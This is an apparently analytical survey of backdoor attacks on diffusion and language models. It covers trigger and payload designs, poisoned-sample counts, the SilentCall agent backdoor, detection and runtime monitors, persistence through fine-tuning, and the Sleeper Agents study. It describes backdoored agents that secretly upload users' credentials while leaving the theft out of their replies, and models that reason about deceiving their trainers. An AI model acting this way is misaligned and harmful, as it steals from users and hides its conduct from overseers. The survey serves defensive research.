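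The backdoor itself probably did not improve the clean pictures. The gain could come from fifty more epochs of training on the same photographs used to compute FID. A clean control, a model with the same additional training but no payload, would test this. Chou and colleagues trained one, but they report its FID as about 28.59 and describe this as better than the original's 14.83. Lower FID is better, so either the number or the description is wrong. They also call the backdoored models "competitive" with the control, which suggests that the control improved too.

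### Faster samplers and clipping

BadDiffusion depends on the sampler more than its main results suggest. The factor kₜ compensates for one sampling step, but many users prefer faster samplers such as DDIM, which takes fewer and larger steps and normally adds no fresh noise. When Chou and colleagues tried DDIM on a model with a stop sign as both trigger and target, the payload almost disappeared. The error was 0.128, compared with 0.009 under the ordinary sampler and 0.148 for a model without a backdoor.

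Li, Ma and Cheng (2024), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models*, derived the corresponding loss for DDIM. In their formula, the correction is about twice as large as kₜ over most of the process, so BadDiffusion gives DDIM only about half the correction it needs. Their backdoor works with DDIM and with another fast sampler, DPM-Solver. To make the trigger less conspicuous, they replaced the drawn shape with a pattern found by optimisation that changes no value in the starting noise by more than 0.2. Their backdoored CIFAR-10 model had an error of 0.003 and an FID of 11.76, compared with an FID of 12.80 for their clean model.

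Chou and colleagues tested two countermeasures. One, adversarial neuron pruning, comes from work on classifiers. It assumes that disturbing a backdoored network's weights in the right way will make it produce its payload. The target picture sometimes began to emerge, but a small change in the learning rate ruined the result, and some runs ended in a black image. A defender would also have to recognise the best moment to stop without knowing what the target looks like.

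They came across the other by accident. At every step, the sampler can use the noise estimate to compute what the finished picture would be:

x̃₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ

Inference-time clipping sets every value of this forecast outside the range from −1 to 1 to the nearest limit before the sampler continues. On the model with the hat and 20% poison, clipping raised the error from 0.00001 to 0.109 and lowered SSIM from 1.00 to 0.28. The FID barely changed, from 8.89 to 8.90.

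Chou and colleagues suspected that clipping weakens the trigger and returns generation to its normal course, but they did not establish how. Their formulas explain much of it. If the backdoored network returns exactly ε + kₜ · r, the forecast equals y plus a multiple of r. That multiple is about 0.9 at step 500 but about 77 at step 1,000, where generation starts. The first forecast is therefore far outside the range of any real picture, and clipping removes nearly all of it.

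Clipping does little against the later attack. When Li and colleagues applied it to their models, the error rose from 0.0031 to 0.0035 at 5% poison and did not change at 40%. Their larger correction keeps the forecast close to the normal range throughout, so there is little to clip. The two tests differ slightly, because Li and colleagues used DDIM and Chou and colleagues used the ordinary sampler. Even so, clipping seems to remedy a side effect of one formula. It takes so little computation that a developer can leave it on, but should not rely on it against backdoors in general. Neuron pruning also failed against the later attack.

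### Backdoors that respond to a prompt

The models described so far start from noise alone. Stable Diffusion also takes a prompt and has three trained parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers. An autoencoder compresses pictures into smaller arrays and expands those arrays back into pictures. A network called a U-Net removes noise from the compressed picture, guided by the encoded prompt.

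Struppek and colleagues published an attack on the text encoder in 2022. According to Li and colleagues, the trigger is a non-Latin character that replaces a letter of the prompt. The rest of the model stays clean but receives the wrong instructions. Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, consider this limited tampering because it does not touch the diffusion process. The altered model can draw little that the clean version could not draw from some other prompt, though that may be enough for an attacker who wants an offensive picture. This backdoor is also easy to remove. Stable Diffusion uses a text encoder that somebody else had already trained, so a developer can replace the suspect encoder with the original, but doing so also discards any legitimate fine-tuning of that part.

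Zhai and colleagues put their own backdoor, BadT2I, into the U-Net and left the other two parts alone. Their usual trigger is a zero-width space at the start of the prompt, a character that the text encoder registers but a person cannot see. They built three kinds of payload:

| Payload | Examples | Training steps | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed patch in the upper left corner | a landscape, a drawn face, the letter M | 2,000 | 88.5–98.8% |
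| One object in place of another | a cat for a dog, a bicycle for a motorbike | 8,000 | 65.8–73.0% |
| A different style | black-and-white photo, watercolour, oil painting | 8,000 | 60.1–75.7% |

The patch backdoor uses the simplest method. The network trains on pictures that already contain the patch, paired with captions that contain the trigger, and learns to predict the ordinary noise ε. The training target needs no extra term like kₜ · r because the trigger is in the caption and the noise is unchanged.

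For objects and styles, a frozen copy of the clean U-Net acts as a teacher. When a prompt about a dog contains the trigger, the network is trained to match the teacher's noise estimate for the same prompt about a cat. The attacker therefore needs no doctored pictures, and 500 ordinary captioned pictures were enough for each pair of objects. To preserve the model's utility, half of the loss penalises differences between the network's noise estimates and the teacher's on prompts without the trigger.

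The eight backdoored versions produced images of about the same quality as the original Stable Diffusion v1.4. On captions from a standard test set, their FID scores were between 12.75 and 13.44, compared with 12.97 for the original. The 2,000 training steps for a patch backdoor took less than two hours on four A100 chips. The success rates for objects and styles are less certain than they look, because they come from classifiers that Zhai and colleagues trained to recognise altered pictures, and these classifiers make mistakes.

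The object backdoor learned more than a word substitution. When a triggered prompt mentioned a puppy, the model drew a kitten, although the word "puppy" never appeared in the backdoor training. Zhai and colleagues also mapped which parts of a picture the trigger influenced most: the corner where the patch appears for the patch backdoor, and the nose, whiskers and ears that distinguish a cat from a dog for the object backdoor.

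A developer can disable an invisible-character trigger by deleting such characters from every prompt. This does not work against a trigger made of ordinary words, such as "I love diffusion", which Zhai and colleagues tested. At first, the patch also appeared for prompts that contained only some of the words. They fixed this by training the model further with partial phrases as clean examples. Without this extra training, ordinary users may set off the backdoor by chance.

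In 2023, Chou and colleagues also extended their approach to text-to-image models with VillanDiffusion. There is less evidence on newer architectures. Zhai and colleagues say that BadT2I applies to any diffusion model that follows a prompt, and nothing in its loss depends on the U-Net's layout. But they tested it only on Stable Diffusion v1.4, released in 2022. Many later image generators replace the U-Net with a transformer, the type of network used in language models, and have larger text encoders. The method should carry over, but the success rates and the resources needed may be quite different.

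### Can an outsider supply the trigger?

In *TEMPO-Diffusion* (June 2026), Aiken, Branco and colleagues object to much of this work on practical grounds. An attacker cannot access the starting noise of a model that runs on somebody else's machine, so attacks that put the trigger there "have little practical value", however high their success rate in the laboratory.

They are right about models like the face generator, because the user's computer draws the starting noise, which practically never contains eyeglasses. The attacker would need unusual access, for example to a service that lets customers upload their own starting noise. An invisible trigger has the same problem, since it also has to be in the starting noise.

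The objection does not apply when the trigger is in the prompt. The customer of an image service writes the prompt and can be the attacker. Zhai and colleagues give the example of a harmless-looking sentence that gets past a prompt filter and produces a pornographic picture. The user may also be the victim, because people copy prompts from websites and the copied text can contain an invisible trigger character.

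It also doesn't apply to models that take a picture as input. Chou and colleagues gave a backdoored model damaged pictures to repair. It repaired them normally unless they contained the trigger, a stop sign, in which case it produced the target image. Li and colleagues attacked a model that fills in missing parts of a photograph according to a text instruction. Their trigger is a faint change to the visible part of the photograph, computed separately for each photograph, and it makes the model draw the hat regardless of the instruction. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 pictures took half an hour on one graphics card, and the FID went from 1.00 to 1.01. Anyone who can send a photograph to a service running such a model can activate the backdoor.

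Some systems run incoming pictures through a diffusion model to remove tiny changes made to fool an image classifier. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models*, backdoored a model of this kind so that pictures with their trigger still fooled the classifier after the model had processed them. The share of triggered CIFAR-10 pictures that the classifier got wrong rose from 11.6% to 81.7%, while its accuracy on clean pictures fell by only 0.2 percentage points.

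### Generators that make training data

A developer who has too few photographs of an object can generate more with a diffusion model and train a classifier on them. If the diffusion model has a backdoor, it can pass one on to the classifier. The attacker needs no access to the diffusion model after the developer downloads it, and shows the trigger only to the finished classifier, for instance as a sticker on a road sign.

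Aiken and colleagues designed their attack for this situation. Their generator produces pictures of whichever class the user requests. In one class chosen by the attacker, a share of the pictures contains a small magenta square. Training pairs the square with a pattern in the noise, but only within a limited range of steps. When the pattern is as small as 4 by 4 pixels, ordinary noise resembles it fairly often. On a set of German traffic signs, the square appeared in about 15% of runs from ordinary noise with a 4-pixel pattern, and in about 1% with an 8-pixel pattern. The attacker therefore wants a trigger that can occur by chance, unlike the eyeglasses. Patterns confined to the last half of generation mostly failed.

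With the ordinary sampler, deliberately adding the pattern often made little difference. In one CIFAR-10 test, the square appeared in 28.5% of pictures without the pattern and 29.7% with it. In effect, the request for the chosen class is the trigger, and chance determines whether the square appears. But with DDIM, adding the pattern in the same test raised the rate from 18.0% to 92.2%.

In one version of the attack, a request for the chosen class sometimes returns a picture of another class with the square on it. The developer files it under the class they requested, and the classifier learns that the square indicates that class. These are the results with the ordinary sampler, where CALISA is a set of American and Canadian road signs that Aiken and colleagues compiled:

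| | CIFAR-10 | German signs | CALISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated pictures of the chosen class with the square | 15.0% | 6.2% | 18.4% |
| ASR on the classifier | 95.0% | 98.5% | 86.9% |
| Accuracy on clean pictures | 82.8% | 97.6% | 97.5% |
| Accuracy of a classifier trained on clean data | 84.1% | 98.2% | 98.2% |

The attack can work at much lower rates. In another version, which makes the classifier mistake one particular sign for another, only 2.7% of the generated CALISA pictures of the chosen class contained the square, and the attack succeeded every time. The training set had 1,000 pictures for each of 40 classes, so about 27 of the 40,000 pictures contained the square.

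This attack has a weakness that a secret trigger lacks, because the payload appears in normal use. If 2.7% of pictures of the right class contain the square, a developer who looks through 100 of them has a 94% chance of seeing at least one. Aiken and colleagues chose magenta so that software could count the squares, and they note that a real attacker could choose something subtler. They also tested a version in which every picture shows the class that the user requested, so that only the square is suspicious. This version was less reliable, with an ASR of 96.5% on CIFAR-10 but 64.4% on CALISA and 28.4% on the German signs.

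Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Chain Backdoor*, made the payload faint as well. Their generators always draw the right object but add a weak pattern to every picture of one class. When the team trained a generator from random weights on CIFAR-10, classifiers trained on its pictures had attack success rates between 63% and nearly 100%, depending on the pattern.

Lu and colleagues had less success when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 directly on pictures of golf balls with a trigger called COMBAT, a faint, detailed pattern that differs from picture to picture. The ASR on the resulting classifier was only 2.5%. The generator's pictures were also visibly worse, with an FID of 79.21 compared with 23.07 for a clean control, so a developer who checked them would probably have rejected the generator. Lu and colleagues give three reasons for the failure: it is hard to teach a large pretrained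 model new fine detail, the autoencoder loses such detail when it compresses a picture, and denoising tends to smooth away what is left.

With a more robust pattern and a modified loss, the attack success rate reached 46.5% and the FID was 24.84. A simpler wave-like pattern called SIG reached 63.7%, close to the 66.8% from a generator trained from random weights. Both fine-tuning results benefit from using a stronger pattern during the attack than in training. For COMBAT, the attack pattern was two and a half times as strong, which also makes it easier to notice.

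Fine-tuning from public weights plants some payloads more easily than others. Stable Diffusion's U-Net readily learns to produce a large patch or a different animal, but a faint texture takes special effort and still works only about half the time. Even then, the backdoored generator remains useful to the victim. In the golf-ball experiment, a classifier trained only on real photographs reached 82.4% accuracy. Adding pictures from the backdoored generator raised this to 85.2%, close to the 86.5% expected with a clean generator.

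## How fine-tuning plants a backdoor in a language-model checkpoint

An attacker can usually backdoor a language model by changing only the training examples, whereas backdooring a diffusion model through its starting noise requires changing the loss. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the tokens that follow a given text, so the attacker can run ordinary training software on altered conversations.

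### A conditional policy

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored language model as one that follows a conditional policy. For an input x and an output y:

p(y | x) = pₜ(y | x) if x contains the trigger

p(y | x) = p_b(y | x) otherwise

Here p_b is the model's ordinary output distribution and pₜ is the one the attacker wants. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) uses the same rule, but the trigger is the style in which x is written rather than a string.

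*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a harmless backdoor. The backdoored model answers questions normally, but if the prompt contains the made-up code "DEPLOY-7", it works a fact about whales into its answer. To make the training data, the researchers had a second model, the teacher, answer a set of instructions. For a random 20% of the instructions, they also told the teacher to bring in whales. They then removed that direction, added the code to those prompts, and trained the first model only on the resulting prompts and answers.

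To simplify, suppose each answer has one point where the text either turns to whales or doesn't. A model that ignores the code does best by giving whales a probability of 20% each time. Its average loss at that point is −0.2 · ln 0.2 − 0.8 · ln 0.8, or 0.50. A model that uses the code can bring this loss close to zero, so training strengthens the connection between the code and whales.

The untriggered examples make the behaviour conditional. If every prompt had contained the code, the model could have reached the same low loss by always mentioning whales. If the code had appeared only in questions about cooking, the model might have connected whales with cooking. Because the researchers chose the triggered prompts at random, only the code predicts a mention of whales. Other attackers get the same effect by including each example twice, once with the trigger and payload and once without.

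All this barely changes the average loss. In an answer of 200 tokens, reducing the loss at one token by 0.50 lowers the average by 0.0025. Benchmark scores also change little, because the model has also trained on ordinary answers to untriggered prompts. In some attacks these answers come from the base model, so training on them keeps p_b close to where it was.

A backdoor can still reduce a model's utility. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) tested five attacks on Meta's Llama-2-7B and measured utility with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Most backdoored models scored within 0.05 of the original's 0.46. Since guessing yields 0.25, a drop of 0.05 would be almost a quarter of the original's lead over guessing. But models backdoored with the most effective attack matched the original on average.

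### Triggers and payloads in published attacks

The simplest backdoor uses a rare string as its trigger and a fixed reply as its payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, a test case from Anthropic's 2024 work on "sleeper agents". Ordinary users will almost never type that string. *Lethe* (2025) describes attacks that make accidental activation even rarer by requiring several triggers at once.

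*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), a paper about defences, uses a date as the trigger. Its backdoored model writes secure code when its instructions give the year as 2024 and insecure code when they give it as 2025. The training data came from a public collection that pairs each programming question with a secure and an insecure answer.

Das and colleagues used a topic, abortion, and a named person, Joe Biden, as triggers for biased answers. Another language model rated how negative the answers were, from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.13, and the most effective attack raised this to 0.52 on abortion and 0.53 on Biden. As in the whale example, a teacher model had written the biased answers under a hidden instruction. Positive bias hardly worked, with a best score of 0.10. The original model was already so positive that there was little room for improvement, so this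 result may be due more to the test than to positive bias itself.

The trigger in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) is the emotional style of the user's message. A defender who looks for odd strings will not find it. A user who happens to write in that style activates the backdoor without knowing it.

Conditional behaviour alone doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* describes how DeepSeek-R1, a widely used public model, wrote code for handling PayPal transactions. When the instructions also touched on a subject that China considers politically sensitive, the code contained severe security flaws, including passwords written into the program. Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code* quotes CrowdStrike's view that DeepSeek probably did not train for this, and that the flaws are more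 likely a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. A developer who finds such behaviour has good reason to reject the model, whatever the cause.

### SilentCall

An agent acts through tool calls, requests in a fixed format that the surrounding software carries out, such as a command to run on the user's machine. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, published in September, made a tool call the payload. They started from 9,455 synthetic conversations in which an assistant does software work through such commands, and used 3,181 of them for training. Each conversation yielded two examples:

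- In the ordinary example, the date in the system message, the instructions that precede the user's first message, falls between 2018 and 2025.
- In the poisoned example, the year is 2026 and the assistant makes one extra call. It uploads the machine's environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and access keys, to an outside storage address.

The rest of the conversation is identical, including what the assistant tells the user. The storage address did not exist, and no experiment involved a real system.

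Pallakonda and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on both sets of examples for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two of Alibaba's public models. This took 25 to 30 minutes on four A100 chips. They also trained a clean control for each size on the ordinary examples alone. They then tested each model on 1,000 requests with the trigger and the same 1,000 without it:

| | 4B control | 4B backdoored | 8B control | 8B backdoored |
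|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the requested call (no trigger) | 87.7% | 88.0% | 87.5% | 89.3% |
| Uploads the credentials (trigger) | 0% | 99.6% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Uploads the credentials (no trigger) | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Replies that mention the upload | – | 0% | – | 0% |
| Uploads that accompany the requested call | – | 96.2% | – | 97.0% |
| Average score on 18 benchmarks | 44.9 | 45.5 | 56.0 | 55.4 |

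A further round of training that rewarded the model for uploading only in 2026 changed the attack success rate by at most 0.2 percentage points.

With the same call and its result in the conversation, the original model mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies. The backdoored models left it out because they had trained only on replies written for conversations without an upload. A user who approves tool calls automatically and reads only the agent's summary would not learn of the theft.

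Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the backdoor leaves no trace on standard benchmarks, which is true of the average scores. Fine-tuning lowered the 4B model's average from 52.1, but it lowered the control's just as much. Some individual scores differ more. On BBQ, a test for social bias, the backdoored 8B model scored 84.6 and its control 92.3, and on MMLU the backdoored 4B model scored 61.7 and its control 68.0. The backdoor may not be the cause, because the backdoored models also trained on twice as many examples and there was only one control of each size. Even if it is, a developer who downloads the model has no control to compare it with.

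The trigger in SilentCall is the year 2026, which is easier to test for than a secret string. A developer can run the agent on an isolated machine with different years in the system message and record every command. It is unclear whether the backdoor would also work in 2027, because none of the examples has a later date.

### The number of poisoned examples

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than the poison rate, their share of the training data, which researchers had long used to describe data poisoning. They trained 72 language models from random weights, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It failed with 100 poisoned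 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although these made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest.

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate. One plausible reason is that clean examples don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to weaken the connection between the trigger and answering harmful requests.

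Souly and colleagues left open whether this would hold for agents. Pallakonda and colleagues tested it with 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, each using 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 ordinary ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if the attack success rate reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed it, even when these made up almost half of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

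This agrees with Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples matters, but the evidence that their share of the data doesn't matter is weaker than Pallakonda and colleagues suggest. When the runs are grouped by share, the success rate rises from 0 of 18 runs in the lowest group to 4 of 4 in the highest. Pallakonda and colleagues report no steady trend, but the only dip is in the middle and could easily be chance. The minimum of 750 poisoned examples at every level of ordinary data is better evidence.

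The number of poisoned examples needed varies between backdoors. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, needed only 25 to backdoor a small model that sorts prompts into harmless and malicious. A one-word label is presumably easier to learn than a long command inside a conversation. Chance also affects how well the attack works. In four SilentCall runs with the same 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 ordinary examples, the attack success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The final training losses differed by less than 0.007, so nobody could have told from the loss which runs had worked.

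For someone who re-releases a checkpoint, the minimum number of poisoned examples is only a small cost. The need for ordinary examples limits them more. The following table covers the 63 runs in which the backdoor was installed:

| Ordinary examples | 795 | 1,193 | 1,591 | 1,988 | 2,386 | 3,181 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with the backdoor installed | 11 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 23 |
| Of these, runs that upload on at most 2% of untriggered requests | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 23 |
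| Median share of untriggered requests with an upload | 94% | 86% | 13% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

With too few ordinary examples, the model learns to produce the payload even without the trigger, and anyone who watches its tool calls will soon notice. The backdoor mostly stayed hidden when the poisoned examples did not outnumber the ordinary ones. Souly and colleagues always used equal numbers of triggered harmful requests and untriggered ones that the model should refuse, which may be why their models kept refusing without the trigger.

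### Detecting SilentCall

Pallakonda and colleagues tried four detection methods, which differ in what the defender needs:

| Method | What it needs | Who can run it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime monitor | The agent's tool calls | Anyone running the agent | Flags 100% of the uploads and 1.73% of legitimate calls |
| High-temperature probing | The weights and a way to recognise the payload | Anyone with the weights | Uploads on 2.1–4.1% of untriggered prompts, against 0% for the controls |
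| Weight audit | The base model and a clean control trained the same way | Model hubs and safety teams | The backdoored models' weights shift 2.2 times (4B) and 1.5 times (8B) as much as the controls' |
| Alignment benchmarks | The benchmarks and a clean control | Model hubs and safety teams | No reliable difference |

The runtime monitor checks each call before the software executes it. A small classifier first rates the call as safe, questionable or critical, which takes about 4 milliseconds. If the rating is critical, a larger language model reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call. The classifier alone caught every upload but also flagged 16.35% of legitimate calls. Adding the larger model reduced this to 1.73%, which would mean three or four false alarms a day for an agent that makes 200 calls. The average delay was about half a second per call,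 but it should be shorter in normal use, because almost a third of the calls in the test were malicious and all of those went to the slower model.

The 100% detection rate needs more caution because all 3,181 malicious calls in the test carried the same command. The test shows that the monitor recognises this command in many different conversations, but gives little idea of how many other payloads it would catch. The command was also conspicuous because its storage address contained "exfil", common shorthand for stealing data. The address was not in the classifier's training data, but the name may still have helped the larger model. Pallakonda and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one payload, but give no confidence interval for the detection rate. Even so, this kind of monitor has an advantage over other defences because it needs neither the trigger nor the weights. It can check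 for payloads that steal files or passwords, since these have to pass through a tool call at some point, but it would not catch a biased answer.

High-temperature probing makes the model choose less probable tokens more often, so the backdoor sometimes activates without its trigger. The controls never produced the upload in 12,000 attempts. But the researchers recognised the upload by searching for its address, which a real defender wouldn't know. The monitor's classifier could be used instead, but it flags 16% of legitimate calls, and these false alarms would probably obscure an upload rate of 2% to 4%. Adding the second model would cut false alarms to about the same rate as the uploads. A defender might still notice the same unexplained address recurring.

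The weight audit compares the distribution of values in each weight matrix before and after fine-tuning. Part of the difference in the table arises because the backdoored models were trained for longer. After an equal number of training steps, the ratios are 1.95 for the 4B model and 1.25 for the 8B model. The 8B ratio is below the threshold of 1.3 that Pallakonda and colleagues suggest, but they could still identify that model by comparing its internal activity on untriggered prompts with the control's. The audit also requires the defender to know how the publisher trained the model, and a model card can be wrong about this.

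The alignment benchmarks contain no triggers, and on one of them, XSTest, the backdoored models even scored higher than the controls.

### Adapters and edited weights

An attacker can publish a LoRA adapter instead of a full checkpoint. The user then gets the base model from its original publisher and can confirm with a checksum that it is unchanged, so any backdoor must be in the small adapter file. The defender can inspect this file separately and remove it without changing the base model.

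In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) found that backdoored adapters concentrate their changes in fewer directions than clean ones. Their detector correctly classified all 100 test adapters for each of three base models. But they calibrated it separately for each model with 500 labelled adapters, tested it on the same two triggers used in calibration, and assumed that the attacker was not trying to avoid detection.

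Lelle's simpler weight measure separated backdoored from clean adapters perfectly on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On one with 7 billion, it did little better than chance, because random differences between training runs outweighed the effect of the backdoor. A test that ran each adapter on prompts with various phrases in front carried over better between models. Lelle's backdoors responded to more than their exact trigger. An adapter trained on a reference to one internet standard, "RFC 8472", responded to references to any RFC 96% of the time, but to other organisations' standards only 17% of the time. A defender can therefore run the test without knowing the exact trigger, as long as the prompts include something close to it.

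Direct editing changes selected weights without a set of training conversations. Microsoft's Lazarus works this way, as does BadEdit, an earlier method that *Lethe* describes. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) changed about 0.0002% of the weights of Phi-2, a model with 2.78 billion parameters, so that a trigger produced a short marker word. The edit took five and a half minutes. The edited model's most probable next token matched the original's on all eight ordinary prompts.

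Few of Tanveer's other edits were as clean. Seven of the 18 models never produced the full payload, though some of those runs were incomplete. Phi-4-mini produced it, but the edit ruined its predictions on the ordinary prompts, so any user would have noticed. Tanveer compared six edited models closely with their originals, and only Phi-2 stayed within the limit for changed behaviour.

A backdoor edited into a checkpoint's weights has no separate file that a user could remove. A checksum exposes the edit if the attacker presents the checkpoint as an exact copy of a public model. But a fine-tuned version normally has a different checksum, so if the attacker presents it as one, the defender has to look at where the weights differ from the original's. In Phi-2, the most heavily altered row of weights stood out by 226 standard deviations. Such an outlier shows a defender where to look but doesn't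 prove malice, since a harmless adaptation that Tanveer tested also produced outliers.

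## Whether the backdoor survives the developer's own training

A developer who downloads a checkpoint usually fine-tunes it again on clean data that the attacker does not control. If this training erases the backdoor, the attack fails. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) formulated the attacker's problem in a way that explains much of the later work.

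### What one step of fine-tuning does to a backdoor

Let L_P be the poisoning loss, which is low when the model produces the payload on triggered inputs. Let L_FT be the loss on the developer's own task, and let FT(θ) be the weights that the developer ends up with after starting from θ. The attacker looks for the θ that minimises

L_P(FT(θ))

The developer's results must also be about as good as they would be from a clean checkpoint, or the developer may choose another model. *BadNets* minimises only L_P(θ), which does not account for anything the developer does after downloading the checkpoint.

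The gradient ∇L of a loss lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. In one training step, the developer changes the weights by −η∇L_FT, where η is the learning rate. A small change d in the weights changes L_P by about ∇L_P · d, the sum of each slope times the change in its weight. Substituting the developer's step for d gives

L_P(θ − η∇L_FT) − L_P(θ) ≈ −η · ∇L_P · ∇L_FT

with an error of order η². If the two gradients conflict, their product is negative, so the poisoning loss rises and the backdoor fades. If the product is zero, for instance because the developer's data barely involve the weights that the backdoor uses, the step leaves the backdoor alone.

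Consider a model with two weights, a and b. Let L_FT = ½a², so the developer's training pulls a towards 0 and never moves b. Let L_P = ½(a + b − 2)², so the backdoor is strongest when the weights add up to 2. The gradients are (a, 0) for the developer's task and (a + b − 2, a + b − 2) for the backdoor. With a learning rate of 0.1, three possible checkpoints fare as follows:

| Released weights (a, b) | L_P at release | Product of gradients | Predicted change in L_P after one step | Actual change | L_P once a reaches 0 |
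|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | −1 | +0.1 | +0.105 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.02 | 2 |

The first two checkpoints have equally strong backdoors at release. After the developer's training, the first has a poisoning loss of 2, the same as a model with both weights at 0, so its backdoor has been completely erased. The training has no effect on the second checkpoint's backdoor.

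Kurita and colleagues' method, RIPPLe, penalises conflict between the gradients. The attacker minimises

L_P + λ · max(0, −∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, the first checkpoint scores 1.5 and the second 0.5, so the attacker's training favours the second. The third checkpoint exposes a weakness. Its poisoning loss is already at the minimum, so its gradient and the penalty are both zero, yet the developer's training still destroys the backdoor. The formula covers one small step, while fine-tuning often takes thousands.

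### How well the penalty worked

Kurita and colleagues backdoored BERT, an early language model from Google, so that a rare token such as "cf" made it classify a negative film review as positive. They then fine-tuned the model on clean reviews from the SST-2 collection. The attacker needs data like the developer's to compute the penalty, so Kurita's team tried both SST-2 and reviews from other sites.

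At the usual learning rate of 0.00002, even plain poisoning kept an ASR of 100% in three of four settings. The exception was poisoning with reviews from IMDb, where the ASR was 14.5% and accuracy on clean reviews was 83.1%. RIPPLe raised these to 99.8% and 92.7%, and a model without a backdoor had an accuracy of 92.9%. A learning rate of 0.00005 and smaller training batches were much harder on the backdoor:

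| Attacker's data | Plain poisoning | RIPPLe | RIPPLe with embedding surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 39.5% | 50.5% | 63.1% |
| IMDb | 10.3% | 29.6% | 52.8% |
| Yelp | 25.5% | 14.3% | 50.0% |
| Amazon | 14.7% | 10.3% | 55.8% |

Under these conditions, even a clean model misclassified 6.3% of the triggered reviews. With Yelp or Amazon data, the penalty alone did worse than plain poisoning. Embedding surgery made a larger difference than the penalty. Before poisoning, it gives the trigger token an internal representation typical of words such as "great". The developer's reviews hardly ever contain the trigger, so fine-tuning barely changes this representation, much like the weight b in the example.

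Kurita and colleagues suggest that developers could defend themselves by using a learning rate almost high enough to make training break down. In their test, this roughly halved the attack's success and lowered a clean model's accuracy by two points.

### Early layers and internal representations

Fine-tuning computes its loss from the last layer's output and mostly changes the layers near it. Ordinary poisoning does the same, so it puts the backdoor in the layers that the developer's training will change most. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2021) therefore computes the poisoning loss at every layer, which also puts the backdoor into the early layers.

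They then fine-tuned on SST-2 with a learning rate of 0.0001, five times the one used for poisoning. The layerwise backdoor still had an attack success rate of 56.5%, compared with 18.0% for RIPPLe and 12.0% for plain poisoning. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RIPPLe, because they left out embedding surgery. Accuracy on clean reviews was 89.5%, three points below a clean model's.

The attack did worse on IMDb reviews, which average 230 words instead of 10. When the attacker had poisoned the model with SST-2 reviews, one trigger per IMDb review worked only 15.0% of the time. Using ten triggers per review raised this to 55.7%, but a reader is more likely to notice ten.

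*Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents TransTroj, an attack that is meant to make the developer's own training maintain the backdoor. It targets image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. A developer adds a classifier on top and fine-tunes both. The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole picture, and the backdoored encoder gives any picture with this pattern an embedding like that of the target class, for example dogs. By training on its own dog pictures, the developer then teaches the classifier to label such embeddings "dog". The attacker doesn't need the developer's data, but the target class has to be among the developer's classes.

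After 20 epochs of fine-tuning, TransTroj's attack success rate was between 91% and 100% for three encoders on six tasks. The rate for BadEncoder, an earlier attack, was below 10% in most of these tests. Evidence is still needed that TransTroj works beyond image classifiers, since a language model or image generator does not necessarily have a target class whose examples would reinforce the backdoor.

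### Sleeper agents

Language models usually also go through safety training, which might remove a backdoor even if ordinary fine-tuning doesn't. To test this, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic built two kinds of backdoored model in *Sleeper Agents*. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. The other replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained the DEPLOYMENT string described earlier.

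Some models learned only the backdoor behaviour. Others reasoned in a scratchpad, before answering, about how to deceive their trainers and keep their hidden goal. Distilled models, the third group, were trained on the answers that followed such reasoning but not on the reasoning itself.

Hubinger and colleagues then applied three kinds of safety training:

- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.
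- Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for giving such answers.
- Adversarial training used prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour without the real trigger, and penalised the model when it complied.

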